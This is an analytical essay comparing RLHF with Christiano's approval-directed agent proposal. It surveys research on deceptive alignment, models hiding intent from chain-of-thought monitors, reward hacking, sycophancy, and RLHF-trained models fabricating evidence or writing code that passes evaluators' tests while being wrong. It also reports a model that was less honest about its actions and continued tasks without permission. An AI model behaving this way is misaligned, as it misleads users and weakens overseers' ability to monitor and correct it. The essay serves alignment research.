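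Christiano gave Arthur much the same rule five years after TAMER, except that Arthur was supposed to predict a considered judgement rather than a quick reaction, as TAMER did. Lambert traces modern RLHF to three areas: the study of human preferences, reinforcement learning together with control theory, and deep learning. Christiano's proposals are therefore one of several sources of RLHF, even if they explain why he and some of his colleagues took up the method.

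Christiano, Leike and colleagues made RLHF practical for more complex tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to score each step so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to maximize those scores.

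People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues could teach it complex new behaviours with about an hour of human time. One was a backflip by a simulated robot, which took about 900 comparisons, at roughly four seconds each. In *Learning from human preferences*, an OpenAI page about the project, Amodei, Christiano and Ray compared this backflip with one trained on a reward formula they had written by hand, and found the second much less elegant. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to define one, which is the advantage Christiano had claimed for approval over goals.

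But these agents were not myopic, because they maximized the sum of predicted rewards over a whole run of play, with later rewards discounted. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its full value. The agent was therefore optimizing for rewards well beyond the second or two of behaviour that people judged. In the earlier example of the building project, such an agent would send Hugh the misleading report, which Arthur's rule was meant to prevent.

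The horizon became shorter when researchers turned to language. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models this way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People saw four continuations of a text, or four summaries, and picked the best. Each continuation or summary got one reward for the whole text, and nothing that happened afterwards affected that reward.

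Christiano took over the team when Irving left. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and again trained the model on one reward per summary. Christiano thought this result was polished enough to use in products. Some of the team began working on that, eventually under Ryan Lowe, and their work led to InstructGPT in 2022. For InstructGPT, people ranked complete replies to a prompt, and each episode ended with the reply.

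The 2017 agents were further from Christiano's original rule than TAMER had been in 2009, and InstructGPT was closer to it again. The shorter horizon probably had more to do with the task than with safety. A summary is finished once the model has written it, but rewarding a chatbot for how a conversation went later would have required a real or simulated user to continue it.

In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano did consider how long to wait before judging an AI's action. He imagined an AI that writes emails for him. It could send the email that he would rate highest on reading it. He could also judge the email after his friend had replied, or look back after three years and ask how much the AI's decisions had contributed to the friendship. To judge an email on reading it, he has to predict whether it will work, and an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know this far better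 than he does. Waiting makes judging easier, but it also gives the AI more room to manipulate whatever he uses to judge. InstructGPT and Arthur are both at the short end of this range, where the risk of manipulation is lowest but the evaluator needs the most help.

In the same conversation he called RLHF "the most basic thing you can do". He liked it because its main assumption is obvious: the person can tell which of two ways of doing something is better.

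### The proposal and the practice, clause by clause

| | Proposal, 2014–2016 | Agents of 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | One overseer, with any AI help he has | People without special expertise | About 40 contractors |
| After how much thought | A few hours in the 2014 version, about a week in a later one | A few seconds | As long as a contractor spends on a ranking |
| What they judge | One action, which may be as small as a step in a search | A clip of a second or two | A complete reply |
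| Horizon | One action | The whole run, with later rewards discounted | One reply |
| How the agent acts | It takes the action with the highest predicted rating | It follows a policy trained for the highest total of predicted rewards | It samples from a model trained to score well without drifting too far from its starting point |
| Whether anyone judges the reasoning | Yes, under internal approval-direction | No | No |
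| Whether the overseer grows with the agent | Yes, by bootstrapping | No | No |

InstructGPT closely matches the proposal in what people judge and over what horizon. As with Arthur, people supply only a few of the judgements and a model predicts the rest, which is what made Arthur practical. InstructGPT most resembles the version of the proposal that learns from examples, where reflection means whatever thinking people actually did before they gave their ratings.

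The difference in thinking time is therefore one of degree, though a large one. Cost explains much of it. If I assume that contractors take ten minutes to rank the responses to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the work comes to 5,500 hours. If each ranking took four hours, the same budget would pay for only 1,375 of them, and the reward model would have to learn from a twenty-fourth as many examples. Developers could have contractors think longer about each judgement, but they would have to cover fewer prompts or spend more. Nothing in the method prevents this, so a supporter of the first-version view can reasonably argue that contractors think so briefly because more time would cost too much.

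RLHF also departs from the proposal, less obviously, in its choice of judge. Arthur answers to Hugh, a particular person whose views are at least roughly consistent. A reward model trained on the judgments of 40 contractors, who often disagree, predicts a kind of average, and may favour a reply that none of them would have picked as the best. An act-based agent was also supposed to serve its own user, but the user who receives the reply isn't necessarily one of those contractors.

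InstructGPT also doesn't apply Arthur's rule when it acts, because it doesn't list its options and compare their ratings. It simply produces a reply, and training has made highly rated replies more likely. A developer could come closer to the rule with best-of-n sampling, which means having the model draft, say, sixteen replies and sending the one that the reward model scores highest. But a literal search over every possible reply would be open to Ryan Carey's objection to maximizing. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits that kind of search, so the practical method may be safer in this respect than the design it came from.

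The bottom two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the view that RLHF is a simpler form of the same proposal. Christiano proposed internal approval-direction for an agent that finds a way to fool its overseer, and bootstrapping for one that becomes more capable than its overseer. The 2017 agents and InstructGPT had no substitute for these methods. Christiano didn't claim otherwise in his 2023 account, because he expected later work to supply what the simple version lacked.

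### Whether the later steps followed

Christiano mentions that his team began to study simple settings in which people needed AI systems to solve subtasks for them. The best-known result is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu and colleagues, including Christiano. A model summarized short passages of a book, then combined groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. The person judging a later stage could read the summaries from the stage before, which took far less time than reading the book. The judge therefore relied on the model's own work to evaluate it, as Hugh relied on Arthur in the 2014 essay, and might never find out if the early summaries had left something out.

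RLHF also gave researchers systems on which to test such methods. In the Filan interview, Christiano suggested having people without expert knowledge train a system to answer expert questions, with whatever AI assistance might help them. Real experts would then grade the answers. This imitates a future in which no human has the expertise to judge, but since experts exist today, they can tell whether the method worked. The experiment would have been difficult to run before anybody could train a language model on human judgements.

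In his 2023 essay, Christiano responded to a related objection, that RLHF covers up problems by teaching models to avoid only what looks bad. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or can use a weak overseer and have stronger overseers check the results. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that matter, in which a model overpowers or misleads the people judging it. He also expected that people who could use RLHF to fix a visible problem would eventually do so, and that without it they would try many other superficial fixes before looking for a deep one.

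Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disputed Christiano's claim that RLHF was not very important commercially. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and thought it had removed an obstacle to selling AI products. Christiano thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Most of their argument was about investment and the speed of AI progress, but part of it was about whether RLHF had been worth developing early as a first step.

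Christiano said that somebody was always going to develop RLHF, and that doing it sooner let researchers start on whatever came next. Habryka recalled that defenders of the work had also argued that it might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had never thought so. If he is right, his plan is not the reason today's assistants are trained with RLHF. RLHF could still be a first version of the proposal in the sense that it has the same structure and leaves room for the same additions.

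The value of an early start also depends on what people did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the most compelling argument against his work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches better suited to small models. This is a criticism of the plan's timing more than of the plan itself.

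Another participant in the discussion explained how OpenAI had trained the two models that Christiano and Habryka were comparing. The earlier one, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The later one, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Both methods selected behaviour using human judgement, so even if reinforcement learning added as little as Christiano believed, OpenAI was still training its models towards what people approved of.

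It matters more whether the simple version can be developed into one that is safe for much more capable systems. Some critics thought the approach was impractical. Christiano accepted that this, if true, would be a powerful argument against his work, because most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF come from what it leads to. He warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wanted each piece of research to address a failure that matters. The work he was most excited about included training systems to give correct answers that their overseers can't easily check, and preventing failures too rare or too harmful to learn from by trial and error.

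Christiano gave three reasons for thinking that the critics had not made their case. Almost all of their arguments apply only to AI beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. The critics also assume that fundamental improvements to RLHF are not feasible. Finally, they treat it as nearly certain that a model will learn to behave well only for as long as it has to, even when its developers take simple countermeasures. Christiano regarded that as a completely open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but couldn't justify putting its probability at 90% rather than 50%.

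## The view that RLHF dropped what made the proposal safe

A person can accept Christiano's account of why he developed RLHF and still think RLHF left out whatever made the proposal safe. Arthur looks no further than its current action and consults a prediction of Hugh's approval whenever it acts. In the full version, it also reasons in steps that Hugh approves of. An assistant trained with RLHF arguably does none of these things. The dispute about whether such assistants look beyond their current action began among people who were comparing RLHF with ordinary language models and didn't have Arthur in mind.

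### Whether RLHF removed myopia

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In early 2023, several people on LessWrong argued that base models are myopic by default and that RLHF had removed this valuable property. They reasoned that prediction training scores each token separately, by the probability the model gave to the actual next token. RLHF gives one reward to the whole reply, so it favours an early token that makes a highly rated ending easier to reach. One critic wrote that the best possible score would go to a superintelligence that worked out which sequence of tokens would best hack human brains and then produced it token by token.

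Another critic had hoped that a myopic model could carry out something like iterated amplification, and thought RLHF had undermined this by making *deceptive alignment* possible. A deceptively aligned model has its own aims and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it.

The reply almost certainly came from Christiano, since the writer mentions talking to people at OpenAI before he started working on RLHF. Part of his answer was that the two kinds of training are more alike than they look. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, they push a model's weights in these directions:

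$$\text{prediction: } \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\qquad\text{RLHF: } \left(r(y)-b\right)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, r(y) is the reward for the whole text and b is the average reward. Both rules make the tokens of a text more likely, but RLHF multiplies the update by the text's reward minus the average. If three replies earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their multipliers are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Christiano described RLHF as predicting which token would come next in a high-reward reply. A developer could get much the same effect by discarding the bad replies and training the model to predict the good ones. The only difference is that RLHF also makes the bad replies less likely.

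Christiano also pointed out that people pursuing goals wrote much of the text that base models learn from. A lawyer, for example, chooses her opening sentence to set up her conclusion, and a model that predicts her writing well has to reproduce that choice. So base models already imitate planning, and he saw no reason to expect RLHF to produce anything very different.

A critic replied with the example of a game in which human players always make the same poor move without noticing. A model trained by reinforcement learning would eventually find the better move, because training selects moves for their results. Christiano agreed, and also agreed that a model trained to imitate people would keep playing at or below their level. He expected RLHF to eventually lead to systems that outperform people and try to fool their raters. The critics were right that the two methods differ here. The texts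 in the first formula are fixed, but the model itself writes the replies in the second, so it can learn from replies that are better, or more manipulative, than anything a person has written.

But this is manipulation within a single reply, and Arthur's rule doesn't prevent it either. The dispute about deceptive alignment is about goals that extend beyond one reply. Christiano said he would be "totally fine" with a model that optimized over a single episode (one prompt and one reply). He worried about a model that gives good replies now to achieve a goal after the episode ends. Such a model could just as well predict tokens accurately for the same reason, so using a base model doesn't remove the risk. He asked for someone to write out the argument that RLHF leads to a treacherous turn in enough detail to criticise, and said there was no evidence for it so far.

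This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF destroyed a safety property of base models. Any loss relative to Arthur depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a whole reply, single-reply RLHF has the same horizon as Arthur. RLHF has a longer horizon only if Arthur's actions are individual tokens. In the LessWrong discussion *on learning to summarize*, about OpenAI's work on summaries, one participant suggested having people label tokens as good or bad, and another observed that this would be OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. Labeling tokens would satisfy the critics, but individual tokens are as hard to judge as Arthur's keystrokes.

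A short horizon also protects less when the overseer considers later consequences. Suppose Hugh would mistakenly give a very high rating to the tenth action in some sequence. A far-sighted agent would steer towards that action. Arthur would do so only if Hugh, making the same mistake, approved of the first nine actions because they lead to the tenth. Someone raised this objection to myopic training in an earlier discussion, and it applies to both approval-direction and RLHF.

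Both sides in 2023 had in mind tests that Ethan Perez and colleagues had published in December 2022. The tests, written largely by language models, measured the views and wishes that models express. On Christiano's reading, models trained with RLHF were as myopic as models trained without it. They expressed a stronger desire to survive, but were less willing to accept that ends justify means. The biggest changes were towards liberalism and agreeableness, followed by Confucianism. Christiano thought that these were basically personality questions, and that the models had mostly learned which answers raters would like. He thought training on written examples with the same content would have shifted them similarly.

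He was probably right that a stated wish to survive reveals little about how a model would act. By the same reasoning, we can't infer much about how far ahead a model plans from an unchanged score for myopia. A later proposal on LessWrong was to test this without asking the model about itself, by comparing prompts that imply it will have to repeat its answer later with prompts that don't. If the model avoids an answer only when the prompt implies repetition, it is making a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Even this would show only that the model looks ahead within one text, and the proposer was still considering whether that matters for deceptive alignment.

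Some of the worry has since moved from RLHF to reinforcement learning used to dramatically raise a model's capabilities, which usually relies on outcome rewards and longer tasks. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, posted about three months after OpenAI described its reasoning model o1, objects to that use but accepts fine-tuning with RLHF as long as it doesn't raise capabilities dramatically.

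### Consulting approval and being selected by it

Arthur consults a prediction of Hugh's approval every time it acts, whereas RLHF uses a prediction of approval to choose the network that will act:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right],\quad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a prompt and y is the network's reply. The maximizing happens during training. Afterwards, developers normally deploy the network without the reward model, so users get a network whose replies scored well. The formula doesn't specify how the network arrives at those replies.

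Suppose a user asks three networks whether her business plan is sound. The first predicts what a careful rater would think of each possible answer. The second follows habits from training, such as naming the biggest weakness and then offering encouragement. The third has an aim of its own and answers well so that its developers won't retrain it. If all three write the same reply, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. They may still behave very differently in a situation that training didn't cover.

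Christiano anticipated this when he discussed blind search in the 2014 essay on Arbital. He gave three reasons why such a search might not produce approval-directed agents:

1. There is very little data on what people approve of.
2. The designers don't control what happens inside the agent. The search will optimize the agent's internals for a goal, namely a high score on whatever test of approval-direction the designers use.
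3. An agent that maximizes reported approval in the tests may not do so elsewhere.

He said that the first and third would also be problems for anyone building an agent with a chosen goal. He did not say this about the second, which counts specifically against approval-direction because the search for an approval-directed agent is supposed to avoid internal goals, which can be acceptable in an agent meant to have goals.

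RLHF did much to reduce the first problem. Base models already contain a lot of information about what people like, and the contractors' rankings were enough to train InstructGPT's reward model. A critic in the 2023 discussions still thought this was very little data compared with what base models learn from, and that biased raters made the problem worse. The other two problems remain. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the score, so it isn't a blind search, but the score is still based on the network's output. In 2014 Christiano expected blind searches to produce components, such as a network that recognises objects. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a whole AI system that way, but today's assistants are closer to that case. (He later withdrew his conclusion that a blind search couldn't produce approval-direction.)

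Defenders of RLHF can answer that every trained network has this problem. In 2023 one critic complained that nobody knows what ChatGPT optimizes for, whereas a base model clearly optimizes for predicting the next token. The reply, again apparently from Christiano, was that people know exactly what both models are optimized *for*, log loss for the base model and reward for ChatGPT, but not what either model is itself optimizing, if anything.

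That defends RLHF against a comparison with base models. The comparison with Arthur is less favourable, because Arthur's designers were supposed to write down the rule by which it acts. But that rule depends on a predictor, and nobody in 2014 knew how to write one. If the designers had trained the predictor instead, they would have faced the same question about what guides a trained network, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued. The 2014 design therefore had an advantage over RLHF only if somebody could build a predictor that does nothing but predict.

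A reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently also by Christiano, separates two dangers in selecting a model by reward. Training might select a model that disempowers people because doing so leads to high reward. It might also select a model with some other ambitious goal that chooses high-scoring actions only as a means to that goal, since gradient descent would favour those actions. In theory, Arthur's rule excludes both because it depends only on the rating of the present action.

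Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the second danger is very unlikely. He thinks models probably don't acquire long-term goals or awareness of their own situation while learning to predict text. They do learn what people mean by a request, so fine-tuning starts with a model that already understands the goal its developers intend. If long-term goals develop only after that understanding, deceptive alignment is very unlikely. This is a reason for optimism about assistants that learned from text first, but it depends on the order in which a network acquires understanding and goals, and researchers would have to measure that order to be sure.

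The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle what guides trained assistants. OpenAI has reported an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. OpenAI regards metagaming as harmless in itself, but says a model would need it to get around monitoring. It also warns that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning is a final aim or a means to one.

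Arthur would metagame constantly, because its job is to work out what its overseer would think. So metagaming alone doesn't show whether an agent is approval-directed or is studying the grader for its own purposes. That depends on whether the model chooses actions by what a person would think of them after long consideration, or only by the score the grader will give.

A second piece of evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two regressions. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. An approval-directed agent with an attentive overseer should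 do neither. But a model that puts too much weight on finishing its present task would also behave this way, so these failures don't show that the model had a goal that outlasts the task.

OpenAI itself treats the matter as open. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so depends heavily on containing its models during research. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will first examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

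### Approval for each step of reasoning

Christiano's proposal also included a remedy for unapproved goals inside the agent. In internal approval-direction, the overseer approves of the agent's thinking as well as its actions. The closest descendant of this idea in machine learning is *process supervision*. Language models often write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the chain, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer.

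Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind on primary-school mathematics. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each model-written solution, which gave labels for 9,856 steps. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct so far. In one experiment, the model writing the solutions generated 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the one the reward model scored highest, until it reached an answer. The researchers then trained it to imitate the resulting solutions.

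In this experiment, each step was its own episode, so the agent received no reward for what a step led to later. This closely resembles the second of Christiano's two standards for internal decisions, in which each decision has its own approval function.

Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often some step was wrong:

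| Training | How the system picked from 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
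| Imitation, then reinforcement of each step | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support Christiano's concern. The models give almost equally good answers, but the one rewarded only for answers more often reaches them by bad reasoning. When asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, that model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly answered 12.

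In the last two rows, however, a reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on steps. (The figures for flawed reasoning are noisy. The 3.8% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake.) Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognising good steps was apparently easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They cautioned that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

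*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested process supervision at OpenAI on a much larger scale and with harder problems. The team collected about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25. When used to select from many solutions to each problem, the reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

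Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. They also thought developers would want to adopt it, since it improved performance. But they tested only how well the reward models could pick out correct solutions, and deliberately didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that feedback on steps produces a better reward model for mathematics. They left open whether a model trained on such feedback would reason in approved ways, given that it would be rewarded for appearing to.

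Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and later researchers found ways to avoid it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model completes a partly finished solution many times. The latest step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, so if six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. Another method, PRIME, derives rewards for steps from outcomes without separate labelling.

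These scores estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, so a step can score well even if a person would object to it. Outside mathematics too, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's single action is correct, so researchers have to estimate its value from eventual outcomes. Process supervision thus kept the form of internal approval, but its labels increasingly came from results. Learned judges of steps can also be gamed, like other reward models, and *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in two standard collections.

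### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from its graders

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One of the guidelines looks like the opposite of Christiano's proposal. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the rule is that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work, should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The purpose is to prevent models from evading those who monitor that reasoning.

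The policy follows from an earlier finding. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 training episodes and writes down its plan in 90 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning can find those 90. If a grader then starts to penalize written plans, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the cheating or by leaving out the plan. If it gives up cheating in 30 of the 90 episodes and leaves out the plan in the other 60, cheating falls from 100 episodes to 70, but the monitor finds none of them, so the developer sees a perfect record and has less information than before.

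Uesato and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that the reasoning a model writes down isn't necessarily the reasoning that produces its answer. Most of the reasoning behind the answer takes place inside the network, as numbers that nobody can read directly. They warned that this matters most where a model might deceive.

Christiano's proposal assumed that Hugh, the human overseer, would rate the real decisions of Arthur, the agent. If Arthur considers looking for flaws in Hugh's computer, Hugh's disapproval stops him from looking. When a grader disapproves of a sentence about such a search in a model's chain of thought, the model learns not to write the sentence, but it may still do the search. The chain of thought is also output, so the model can satisfy the grader by writing something more agreeable.

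OpenAI's policy therefore does not strictly follow internal approval-direction. It meets only the first of the standards Christiano described in 2015, under which the agent reasons in whatever way is expected to lead to a highly rated action. He preferred the second standard only where programmers could implement it, and grading written thoughts may not implement it.

It also addresses a danger in the proposal's use of approval. In the 2014 essay, approval was meant to keep Arthur's thoughts legible, since Hugh could approve only of thinking he could follow. But OpenAI's experience suggests that in today's models, enough pressure to produce approved thoughts makes them less reliable as evidence. Christiano recognised in general terms that an agent might win approval by unsound means, but he didn't apply that worry to the overseer's view of the agent's reasoning, on which several of his other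 safeguards depended.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken its own rule against grading chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written by an outside reviewer, explains that the language models acting as graders could read the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's own analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, made the company less concerned about these particular incidents, and the reviewer mostly agreed with it. OpenAI kept the rule anyway because it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning harder to monitor, though how much it would take is uncertain.

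Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't make it trustworthy either, because the reward for the final answer still shapes it, and a model may stop writing down its thoughts about oversight for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI now tests, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Apollo Research is also due to examine the claim that any reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

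## What happens when models are trained on the approval of fallible people

Christiano expected that if Hugh, the overseer, was careless, he would get a half-hearted agent, notice the problem and correct it. This depends on errors in a single judgement staying mild and visible.

The main experiments on this question date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Measurements of small open models in 2026 have changed our understanding of where some of the bad behaviour comes from.

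### What raters reward

The best-studied error is sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When they responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

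To find out whether ratings encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which agreed more with the user. The team then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was modest, as no feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

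Optimization can turn a modest premium into a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model's possible replies either agree with it or correct it. Light training against a reward r makes agreement more common if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\mid\text{agrees}\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[r\mid\text{corrects}\right]$$

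where the averages are over the replies the model gave before that training. For example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.7 higher than every correcting one. That gap corresponds to raters who prefer agreement about two times in three. In the exact solution for RLHF, the model ends up agreeing a third of the time if β, the weight of the penalty for drift, is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 0.1.

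Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, drafting more replies made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest, where the reward was sound, which is not how a uniformly half-hearted agent would behave.

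Errors are also more common on hard questions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a persuasive endorsement of each one and an explanation of why it was wrong. The workers, who had no internet access, usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

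### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, agrees with a user's opinions, and protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

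In all nine combinations of model and test, the model scored at least 92% as high after only imitating example replies as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. One of the largest late increases came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which doesn't involve raters. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after imitation, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after this last stage.

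In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues studied 13 versions of models from five families. They separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how strongly the model initially favored its answer. If the right answer leads the suggested one by 3 units of log odds and the suggestion reduces that lead by 2, the model keeps its answer. If the lead was only 1, the same suggestion changes the answer. Counting changed answers therefore makes a confident model look less open to influence than it is.

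The researchers found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. But base models mostly kept an answer they had given when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model, including versions that had only imitated examples. (The base models in Yang and colleagues' tests gave up correct answers much more readily, but they faced a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals.)

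Some sycophancy is therefore not evidence about approval. It counts more against imitation, another member of Christiano's act-based class, because an imitator can pick up deference from the examples it copies. But these results don't rule out ratings as a cause. Developers may take their examples from existing models, which may have learned from ratings, and none of the models in the two studies was a leading commercial system. Sharma and colleagues also pointed out that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should remove it, whatever its source.

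### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

An assistant that agrees too readily is easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible error. They used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only makes it look right.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing website had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a hard problem, and they could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version they were seeing. They earned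 more for correct verdicts.

The researchers tried three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements by people with no time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in their collection, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

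| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, raters without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

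The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. In the reading task, they also more often marked a wrong answer as certainly correct. Their effort did not drop. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later version and wrote slightly more tests.

The programming results closely resemble the earlier example of the report that puts bad news on page two because Hugh reads only page one. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Their logic was also more tangled and split into fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read and left evaluators relying on those tests. In the reading task, the trained model fabricated more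 convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer.

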